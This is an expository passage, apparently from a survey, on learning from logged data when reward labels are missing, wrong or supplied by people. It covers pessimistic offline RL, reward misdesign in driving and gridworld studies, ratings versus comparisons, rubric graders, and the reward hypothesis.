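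$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

where $c$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 for one inside. Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never leave the data. The proof covers ATAC and PSPI among others. The idea is that a pessimistic policy has to do well under every reward that matches the labels on the data, including one that subtracts a huge penalty everywhere else.

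Behavior cloning also chooses recorded actions, but without accounting for where they lead. If someone stopped recording just before an accident, a cloned policy will copy the last recorded action and end up in a state the log doesn't cover. A pessimistic value function gives such states a low value and passes it back to earlier steps, so the policy changes course earlier.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. The agent earns 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava or reached a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so those trajectories count as the longest. The simple table-based algorithm starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action recorded $n$ times. It learned the same policy under all three wrong rewards and reached the key each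 time, while cloning failed.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the algorithm plans 30 steps ahead and counts every step beyond the end of the record as −1. The record of the lava route ends after 10 steps, leaving 20 unknown steps. The record of aimless wandering ends after 20, leaving 10, and the key route leaves none. Ignoring the other penalties and discounting:

| Reward used | Lava | Wandering | Key |
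|---|---|---|---|
| true | −1 − 20 = −21 | −10 | 1 |
| zero | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| random, average 0.5 per recorded step | 5 − 20 = −15 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 15 |
| negated | 1 − 20 = −19 | −10 | −1 |

The key scores highest in every row. Under the negated reward, the lava gives a reward of 1, which is far too little to make up for 20 unknown steps.

The example works because of *length bias*: longer trajectories in the log are closer to optimal. Hopper logs have it because falling ends an episode. Length bias is one form of *positive data bias*, which means that policies that stay within the data do well on the true task even if they optimise a wrong reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Leaving out an allowance for approximate solutions, a dataset has a positive bias of $1/\varepsilon$ for a set of rewards if

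$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

for every $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem above with some reward from that set. The bias is infinite if an optimal policy produced all the data, because the only way to stay inside such a log is to behave optimally.

Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training on the three wrong rewards and comparing the worst result with the best achievable score. If the best score is 100, ATAC's worst result of 91.5 on the medium hopper log gives an estimate of $100/(100-91.5)$, or about 12. Its worst result on the medium-replay log is 48.1, for an estimate of about 1.9.

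### Where wrong rewards failed

The medium-replay log comes from many policies, so it contains many ways to avoid falling. PSPI, trained on negated rewards from this log, stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31. The true reward is 1 for each upright step plus more for forward speed, so the robot was probably standing still. Variety in a log normally helps because it gives the learner better behaviour to choose from, but the learner needs a reward to choose well among many safe behaviours.

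In most half-cheetah logs, staying inside the data gives no advantage because no episode ends early. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than behavior cloning. On the medium-expert log, which mixes good and mediocre running, conservative Q-learning scored lower as the labels moved further from the truth, falling from 81.2 with all-zero rewards to 42.4 with negated rewards.

Conservative Q-learning also collapsed on most of the walker logs, but it is unclear whether the wrong rewards were the cause. On the medium log, it scored 2.1 when trained with the true reward but with the falls deleted, about the same as when every reward was zero. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable without the signal that marks the end of an episode. Similarly, deleting the falls from the medium-replay hopper log lowered implicit Q-learning's score from 61.0 to 6.1, even with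 correct rewards.

Two choices in the experiments also make the successes less useful to someone who has no reward. Li and colleagues changed Meta-World so that episodes end on success. In the original version, every trajectory lasts 500 steps, and they note that such data generally have no positive bias. They also tuned the strength of pessimism for each dataset and wrong reward, using the true score to choose among up to four settings. Their results therefore show that a good setting often exists, but someone without a reward couldn't use the true score to find it.

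The experiments provide a useful control for benchmarks. If an algorithm scores 90 both with true rewards and with all rewards set to zero, the score is little evidence of how well it uses rewards. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, and newer benchmarks need the same check.

### Zeros for the unlabelled part

Often a person has labelled a small part of the log with rewards. Yu and colleagues keep those labels and give every other step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero by shifting the scale. This adds data but introduces false labels, and whether it helps depends partly on which steps a person labelled.

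Suppose the cup robot's owner labels a random tenth of the deliveries, and missing labels count as zero. The average label on every kind of step is then a tenth of its true reward, so policies keep the same ranking, although pessimism now has a larger effect relative to the rewards. But if the owner labels 90% of the slow deliveries, worth 0.5 each, and 10% of the fast ones, worth 1 each, the slow deliveries average 0.45 and the fast ones 0.1, so the slow ones wrongly look better.

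Yu and colleagues prove a bound that sets this *reward bias* against *sampling error*, the error from having too little data. Reward bias grows in proportion to the length of the task, while sampling error grows with its square, so extra data with false zeros is most likely to pay off in long tasks with very few labels. They tested the method on the hopper with 10,000 labelled steps and 1 million unlabelled ones, using conservative Q-learning:

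| Labelled log | Unlabelled log | Labelled part only | Zeros for the rest | Zeros, filtered | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Giving the unlabelled data zero rewards lowered the score in the second and third rows, for different reasons. In the second, using true rewards for all the data did just as badly, so the problem was the mediocre extra data rather than the false labels. In the third, true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, but zeros lowered it to 9.9. The filtered version, which keeps an unlabelled step only if its conservative $Q$ value is high compared with those of the labelled steps, fixed both cases.

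The strong result in the last row is weak evidence for the method, because about 99% of the combined data came from an expert. A conservative algorithm stays close to such data whatever the labels. This is another example of the infinite positive bias in data collected by an optimal policy.

The maze results are harder to explain away. With 10,000 labelled expert steps in the large Ant Maze, training on the labelled data alone scored 0.7. Adding the unlabelled data with every reward set to zero raised the score to 33.1, filtering raised it to 47.1, and using the true rewards for all the data gave 50.2. Training a model to predict the missing rewards gave 0.0. Yu and colleagues point out that a zero can only underestimate a reward, whereas a learned model can also overestimate it, which steers the policy towards the overestimated steps. They suspect that their reward models had too few labels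 to generalise well.

### Learning the missing labels from a few

Other work has had more success with learned labels. Konyushkova and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise in images when the robot arm had solved its task, then used it to label the whole log. In one version, they started with only 181 to 371 episodes per task marked as successes. They labelled the steps of those episodes 0 up to a chosen time and 1 afterwards. They labelled every step of the other episodes 0, although some of those had also succeeded. To correct the false labels, they split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, used each to relabel the other half, and repeated this.

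A second version used correct labels for every step of the 16 to 47 annotated episodes and zeros for the rest. Both versions came close to the performance achieved with the true reward, while cloning the successful episodes reached between a third and two thirds of that performance. The second version hardly improved with eight times as many annotated episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step-by-step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but worth collecting when there are only 20 to 50.

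They also annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between classifiers, which made the total labelling effort somewhat larger. The results also depended on the policy algorithm. Their main results use a method that learns values from the predicted rewards but picks actions by weighted cloning. D4PG, which optimises its actions directly against the learned values, failed completely on all four tasks when given the same kind of predicted rewards.

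They also found that some inaccurate classifiers still led to good policies, possibly in part because of the data. Episodes stopped 20 steps after a success and otherwise ran to 400 steps, a rule similar to the one that gave Li and colleagues' Meta-World data a positive bias. The classifier study did not include a run with every reward set to zero, which would have shown how much the classifier added.

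People may find it even easier to supply pictures of the finished task. In *Example-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning without Rewards*, Hatch, Yu and colleagues train a conservative $Q$-function directly from a few such images. They report a 53% improvement over earlier imitation and reward-learning methods on robot manipulation.

### Which steps to label

When labels are hard to get, it matters which states are labeled. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small simulated worlds and simplified video games. The researchers chose a limited set of states, filled in the true reward wherever those states occurred in the log, put zeros everywhere else as Yu and colleagues do, and trained a policy.

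No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked best in every environment. In a world of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling half the states at random scored 0.7 out of a possible 1.0, while favouring the states that appear most often in the log scored 0.2. A policy has to go through the passage, but the passage may rarely appear in the log. Random labelling did badly on a path beside a cliff, where an unlabelled cliff edge gets a reward of zero and so looks harmless. With 30% of states labelled, it led to an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 when the labels went to states that the current policy was visiting.

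There are about $10^{14}$ ways to choose 25 states out of 50, so finding the best set by trying them all would take more than 100,000 years at 2,000 tests a minute. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, needs at most 1,250 tests and came close to the best result. But each test requires measuring the true return of a newly trained policy, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

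The best sets shared some features that a person could use without running any tests. They included the goal and other states along good routes. In worlds where actions sometimes misfire, they also included states just off those routes, from which the agent has to recover. Hazards got labels early. For the cup robot, this would mean labelling the cup's arrival on the table, the positions where it tends to slip, and the edge of the counter. All of this assumes that the person can give the correct reward for a state when asked.

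### One log, two owners

Suppose two people have the same cup log, but one wants speed and doesn't mind a spill, while the other wants every cup carried level. If the reward column is all zeros, the algorithm gets identical input from both and, apart from chance, returns the same policy, which can't be the best one for both of them.

Better recording helps only with some preferences. If the owners stop the log whenever a cup breaks, a pessimistic learner may well avoid breaking cups. Li and colleagues did something similar for safety by deleting every unsafe step from 16 simulated navigation datasets and training ATAC on the rest, with no further information about safety. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. Spills are different because the cup still reaches the table and the log continues. The owners could delete every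 delivery with a spill, but they would first have to judge the deliveries, and those judgements are the missing information.

Robustness to wrong labels becomes a problem when the labels are right but reward unusual behaviour. Someone who wanted a hopper to stay in place would have needed something like the negated reward, but ATAC produced a fast runner when trained on the medium log with that reward. Li and colleagues raise a more serious version of this problem, in which an offline learner can reproduce social bias in its dataset and relabelling the data with a better reward may not easily correct it.

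When a log contains many kinds of behaviour, a person has to choose between them. Shin and colleagues used a single log of random trips through an open maze to train one policy that circled clockwise and another that circled counter-clockwise. No fixed way of filling in the rewards could have produced both policies. The difference came from comparisons between pieces of the log.

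## Scores, ratings and hand-written rewards as labels

The most direct way to add rewards to a dataset that lacks them is to have people supply them. An engineer can write a formula that computes a reward from each recorded state, or people can watch the recordings and score them. An offline algorithm can train on labels from either source, but mistakes in the labels are hard to spot by looking at the numbers.

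### Formulas written by hand

Driving is a useful test case because people mostly agree about very bad driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of their reward functions in detail. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could score both trips with nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

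It is easy to make this mistake when rewards add up over a trip. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. On a 10 km trip it has earned 5 by the halfway point, so crashing there leaves a return of 2, while staying parked earns 0. A penalty of 15 puts the two trips in the right order, because the crash then scores −10. To check whether a penalty is large enough, Knox and colleagues work out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

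$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With returns of 0, 10 and −10, $p$ is one half, so a car that crashes on every second trip, or once every 15 km, scores the same on average as a parked one. Under this simple reward, with a crash penalty of $P$, a car that crashes once per $P$ kilometres always scores the same as a parked one. A designer who would tolerate one crash per 100,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 100,000.

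Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does, and still be worth deploying. Designers might defend a small crash penalty on the grounds that a huge one teaches an inexperienced car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

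In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward also encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process had trained a car, watched it and adjusted the reward by trial and error.

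In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a much simpler task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms. Almost all the participants shaped the reward anyway, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some grid layouts.

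One participant thought that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though they seem to rank the four situations sensibly. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, and a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants had judged how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up. The cup robot's owner could make the same mistake by giving 0.1 for every step with the cup held level and 1 for putting it on the table. With a discount of 0.99, holding the cup level forever is worth 10.

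Trial and error can also fit a reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions on the same task. One led to an average score of about 94,000 with a discount of 0.8 and about 13,000 with a discount of 0.99. When they ranked all the reward functions by performance at each of those discounts, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

Trial and error at least lets someone notice an agent standing at the water. An engineer who has only a log can't run the new policy, but can still pick pairs of recorded trips and check that the better one has the higher return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops this kind of check into a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations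 the designer had in mind, and plan cautiously elsewhere. In either case, the formula can only use what the log measures, so it can't penalise a spill if the log doesn't record where the coffee went.

### Two raters and two clips

A person watching a video can recognise a spill without having to define one, so ratings avoid that problem. But the number depends on who gives it. Suppose two people rate the same two clips of the cup robot out of 5:

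| | Cup carried at a tilt | Cup carried level |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two raters agree that the level carry is better, and by how much. But if their labels are pooled, rater 2's score of 3 for the level carry ranks below rater 1's score of 4 for the tilted one. Averaging would fix this if both raters scored every clip, but a project might collect only one rating per clip to save money. If rater 1 scores the tilted carry and rater 2 scores the level one, the worse carry gets the higher label.

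The usual fix is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Rater 1 averages 4.5 and rater 2 averages 2.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Both pairs of ratings become −1 and 1, which is correct here.

The same four numbers could also come from two equally strict raters, one who watched two careful deliveries and one who watched two clumsy ones. Standardising would again give −1 and 1 for each rater, wrongly ranking the better clumsy delivery above the worse careful one. Researchers can't tell this case from the first by the ratings alone, but they can guard against the error by assigning clips to raters at random or by having everyone rate some of the same clips.

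Real raters also divide the scale in different ways. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let eight people choose how many rating classes to use for clips of simulated robots. They used from 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in certain classes. A rater's standards can also drift as good behaviour becomes more common or the rater gets tired.

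A rating can also depend on what the person has just watched. A small spill may look minor after three broken cups but clumsy after three perfect deliveries. To try to keep scores consistent, *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows the person four clips they have already scored and lets them revise those scores. This means the person is partly making a comparison. In a small test, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button.

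### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

The effect of context on ratings is clearest when a person rates a robot that is still learning. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict a person's feedback on each action, then picks the action with the best predicted feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER fits this model to all the feedback so far. Using all the feedback makes sense only if people judge an action the same way however well the robot is currently doing.

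MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route. Participants rated the first step of that route from −50 to 50:

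| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if they had seen the dog do worse and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage, $Q-V$, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose throwing the cup is worth 0, carrying it at a tilt 0.5 and carrying it level 1. A tilted carry then has an advantage of about 0.5 for a robot that nearly always throws the cup, but about −0.5 for one that nearly always carries it level. For the second robot, a level carry has an advantage of about 0 because it is no longer an improvement.

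Their own algorithm, COACH, adjusts the current policy immediately after each piece of feedback, so it doesn't matter that the baseline moves. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three of them. In a separate test, the researcher used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still. One more reward for staying made it drive off, because that reward was small enough to lower the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving.

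In a fixed dataset, these labels become outdated. If the owner rated the cup robot throughout its training, the log might contain early carries with the cup tilted, labelled 0.5, and later carries with the cup level, labelled 0. An offline algorithm that treats the labels as rewards will learn to tilt the cup. Recording which policy was running at the time would help, but someone would still have to work out how good each old policy was. Rating the recordings afterwards in shuffled order is safer. The previous clip can still influence each rating, but the effect is no longer tied to the robot's progress.

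### Ratings against comparisons

Comparisons avoid the problem of raters using a scale differently, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same behavior. Combining the choices of people who disagree about which behavior is better is a separate problem. It is less clear whether comparing is also quicker or more accurate than rating.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people per task. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into choices, so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. Four of the tasks were:

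| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. This suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads. The taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

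White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have found the opposite, that rating is faster than comparing. Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating short clips of simulated robots as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips. They averaged 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices. However, each choice involves two clips, so they got through about 17 clips a minute when choosing. Shah and colleagues timed people on a fixed set of items, so those who compared presumably gave fewer answers. Rating can therefore be faster per answer even when comparing is faster per clip. Calling a clip good or bad is also quicker than estimating the distance between two cities.

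In the robot study, ratings led to policies that were as good as those from comparisons or better, and participants found rating less demanding. To learn from the ratings, White and colleagues train a reward model that adds up predicted rewards over a clip and scales the total to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the person puts the clip in class $i$ is then

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}}$$

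where $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the edges of the class and $k$ reflects how consistent the person is. With two classes that meet at 0.5 and $k=30$, a clip with $\tilde R=0.6$ has a 95% chance of being called good. The method sets the edges so that each class holds the same share of clips as the person put in it. For someone who calls 80% of clips bad, "bad" covers the bottom 80%. This adjusts for strictness, but like standardising, it can't distinguish a strict rater from a poor set of clips.

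The newer method from Kharyal and colleagues uses only the order of the classes. It draws one clip from each class, ranks those clips by predicted return, and penalises the gap between each clip's rank and its class. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes put 4,000 pairs of clips in order, while a hundred comparisons cover only a hundred pairs directly. But one careless rating affects many of those 4,000 pairs. In tests with six or seven people per task, the method produced better policies than the method of White and colleagues. It also matched or beat comparison-based methods, but only in tests where a program supplied the feedback.

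Ratings and choices about text often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same pairs of chatbot responses. People's ratings and choices conflicted on 58% of the pairs, counting a tie in one and a preference in the other as a conflict. The conflicts tended to involve responses of similar quality. The researchers also trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by a language model, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing between responses, the choice-trained system led the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the rating-trained system did slightly better, with a lead of 5 points compared with 4 for the choice-trained one.

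Theory also gives no general answer on whether comparisons work better than ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that comparisons do better when ratings are extremely biased, but finds no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and noisy.

### How much better

A choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one, and an algorithm needs that information when it can't improve every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best available language model from choices alone. Suppose one model gives safer medical advice and another writes better birthday messages. Two people could prefer the same response to each request, but one could care more about the medical advice and the other about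 the birthday messages. Their choices would be identical, so an algorithm would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

To measure the strength of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation put the amounts on a common scale, but this again assumes that the labellers saw comparable responses.

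In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts people would pay favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a larger test, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each case by the amount people would pay widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, but this measure favours the method trained on such amounts. The choice-trained model did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on the amounts seems to have shifted effort from small improvements to large ones, as intended.

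A simpler option is to have people show the strength of their preference on a slider, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) did for pairs of robot trajectories. This improved learning considerably over plain choices, both in simulation and with real users, who found plain choices only slightly easier. With both sliders and payments, people still compare two items directly, which avoids some of the trouble with rating each item separately.

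### Automatic checks and rubrics

Language-model developers often avoid human scores by using tasks with answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual checks, which compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run a program against a set of tests. The reward is then simply

$$r=\text{match}(\text{correct answer},\ \text{model's answer})$$

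which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A check like this suits a fixed dataset because it gives the same result whenever it runs, so a developer can label a million old answers without asking anyone. But it produces an outcome label for the whole answer, and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. It also requires a correct answer to exist, which rules out tasks such as writing a condolence letter.

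For those tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another language model marks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check as a rubric with a single criterion. A longer rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about a dangerous interaction and 1 for plain wording. A response that met every criterion except the warning would score 6 out of 9, although the omission could kill someone. The weights are a small hand-written reward, and whoever writes them can get a trade-off wrong, as the driving researchers did.

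Rubrics can also add detail where automatic checks exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also describes a project that combined automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones, and got better results than with either alone.

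The marks are useful only if the grader judges roughly as people do. Bansal and colleagues measured this for overall choices between responses, without a rubric. They took the majority view of three people and measured how often another judge agreed with it, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model far weaker than today's graders, agreed 60.5% of the time, and a fourth person agreed 62.7% of the time. A stronger model could agree more often, but the fourth person's result reflects disagreement among people, so a single score can't match all of them.

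## Whether a person's preferences can be written as a reward

Better scales, raters and rubrics can bring labels closer to the correct reward only if a correct reward exists. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that one does. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, every goal or purpose can be understood, without losing anything, as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and *scalar* means that it is a single number.

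The hypothesis in that form is too loose to prove or refute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made it precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles over histories, such as a 90% chance of a clean delivery and a 10% chance of a spill. They prove that a reward on single steps can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

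### Five conditions on preferences

*Completeness* requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent, which rules out having no view. Suppose the cup robot's owner has to choose between a delivery that wakes the baby and one that chips a grandmother's cup, and can't say which is worse. An indifferent person would choose the noisy delivery as soon as it became slightly better, say by arriving a second sooner. This owner still couldn't choose, and so isn't indifferent.

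*Transitivity* means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An owner violates this condition by preferring a fast delivery to a tidy one, a tidy one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a fast one.

*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Suppose the owner wants the fastest carry that spills at most 5% of the time. A steady carry takes 30 seconds and never spills. A rushed one takes 20 seconds but spills 10% of the time, which is over the limit, so the owner prefers the steady one. Now suppose the robot flips a coin before each delivery and, on tails, uses a slow carry that takes 40 seconds and never spills. If it uses the rushed carry on heads, it averages 30 seconds and spills 5% of the time, which is within the limit. If it uses the steady carry on heads, it averages 35 seconds,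 so the owner now prefers the mixture with the rushed carry. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can break independence.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be prompt coffee, B late coffee and C a scalded child. An owner who would accept no risk of scalding, however small, to get the coffee sooner violates continuity. For this owner, every gamble with some risk of scalding is worse than late coffee, and the gamble with no risk is prompt coffee, which is better. Few people hold this preference consistently, though, since anyone who lets a robot carry hot coffee near children accepts some risk.

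The remaining condition concerns time, and Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Write $u(h)$ for how good a history $h$ is. If the same step $t$ comes before two histories $A$ and $B$, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on $t$:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1$$

The factor can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Suppose the owner normally prefers the red cup to the blue one, but prefers the blue one after promising it to a guest. Representing that reversal would require a negative factor.

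When all five conditions hold, the value of a history follows the rule

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This resembles the recursion for $Q$, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Standard offline algorithms use one fixed discount, so a person could satisfy all five conditions and still have preferences that those algorithms can't represent exactly.

The conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, every outcome can be given a number so that the preferred gamble has the higher average. If the outcomes are whole histories, the reward can be defined as the change in value at each step, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, and these changes add up to the value of the full history. But the reward for lowering the cup might then depend on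 everything the robot had done since morning. The condition about time allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

### When a step changes how much the future matters

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the same four older conditions and add *memorylessness*, which means that the past doesn't change which of two futures is better. This sounds like enough to justify ordinary rewards, but it isn't. They prove that each step may need two numbers, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything that follows:

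$$u(t\cdot\tau)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the rest of the trajectory. An ordinary discount is the special case where $m$ has the same value at every step, such as 0.99. In general, the multiplier can differ between steps and can be larger than 1.

Suppose a clean delivery is worth 1 and a spill −1, and a guest's arrival makes the rest of the delivery matter three times as much. A clean delivery is still better than a spill, so the preference is memoryless, but the gap in value has grown from 2 to 6. A plain sum of rewards can't reproduce this change if the state doesn't record the guest. Adding a reward for the arrival raises the value of both futures equally, so the gap stays at 2.

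Suppose guests come on half of all days, and the owner can guarantee a clean delivery either on days with guests or on days without. Under a plain sum, these options are equally good, but this owner would choose the days with guests. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a plain sum is correct only under a stronger condition, *additivity*, which rules out such cases and forces every multiplier to be 1. Under additivity, the robot can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

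### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some simple instructions also break the condition about time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Their main example works like exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

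Suppose the cup robot has two arms. It picks up the cup at the counter with the left or right arm, puts it on a trolley, and later lifts it onto the table with either arm. The owner wants it to use each arm once, so that they wear evenly. Let $r_1$ be the reward at the counter and $r_2$ the reward at the table. The four possible deliveries have these returns:

| Arms used | Return | Acceptable? |
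|---|---|---|
| left, right | $r_1(L)+\gamma r_2(R)$ | yes |
| right, left | $r_1(R)+\gamma r_2(L)$ | yes |
| left, left | $r_1(L)+\gamma r_2(L)$ | no |
| right, right | $r_1(R)+\gamma r_2(R)$ | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to $r_1(L)+r_1(R)+\gamma r_2(L)+\gamma r_2(R)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The owner therefore can't pick rewards that make both acceptable deliveries score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the owner makes the two acceptable deliveries tie for best, the two unacceptable ones tie with them.

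"Always move in the same direction" cannot be written as a reward for a similar reason on a grid where the state is only the robot's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which cannot be written as a reward because any reward that makes the even mixture optimal also makes "always play rock" optimal.

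Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no matching reward by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random tasks may be stranger than the ones people want. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists, but it requires a complete model of a finite environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

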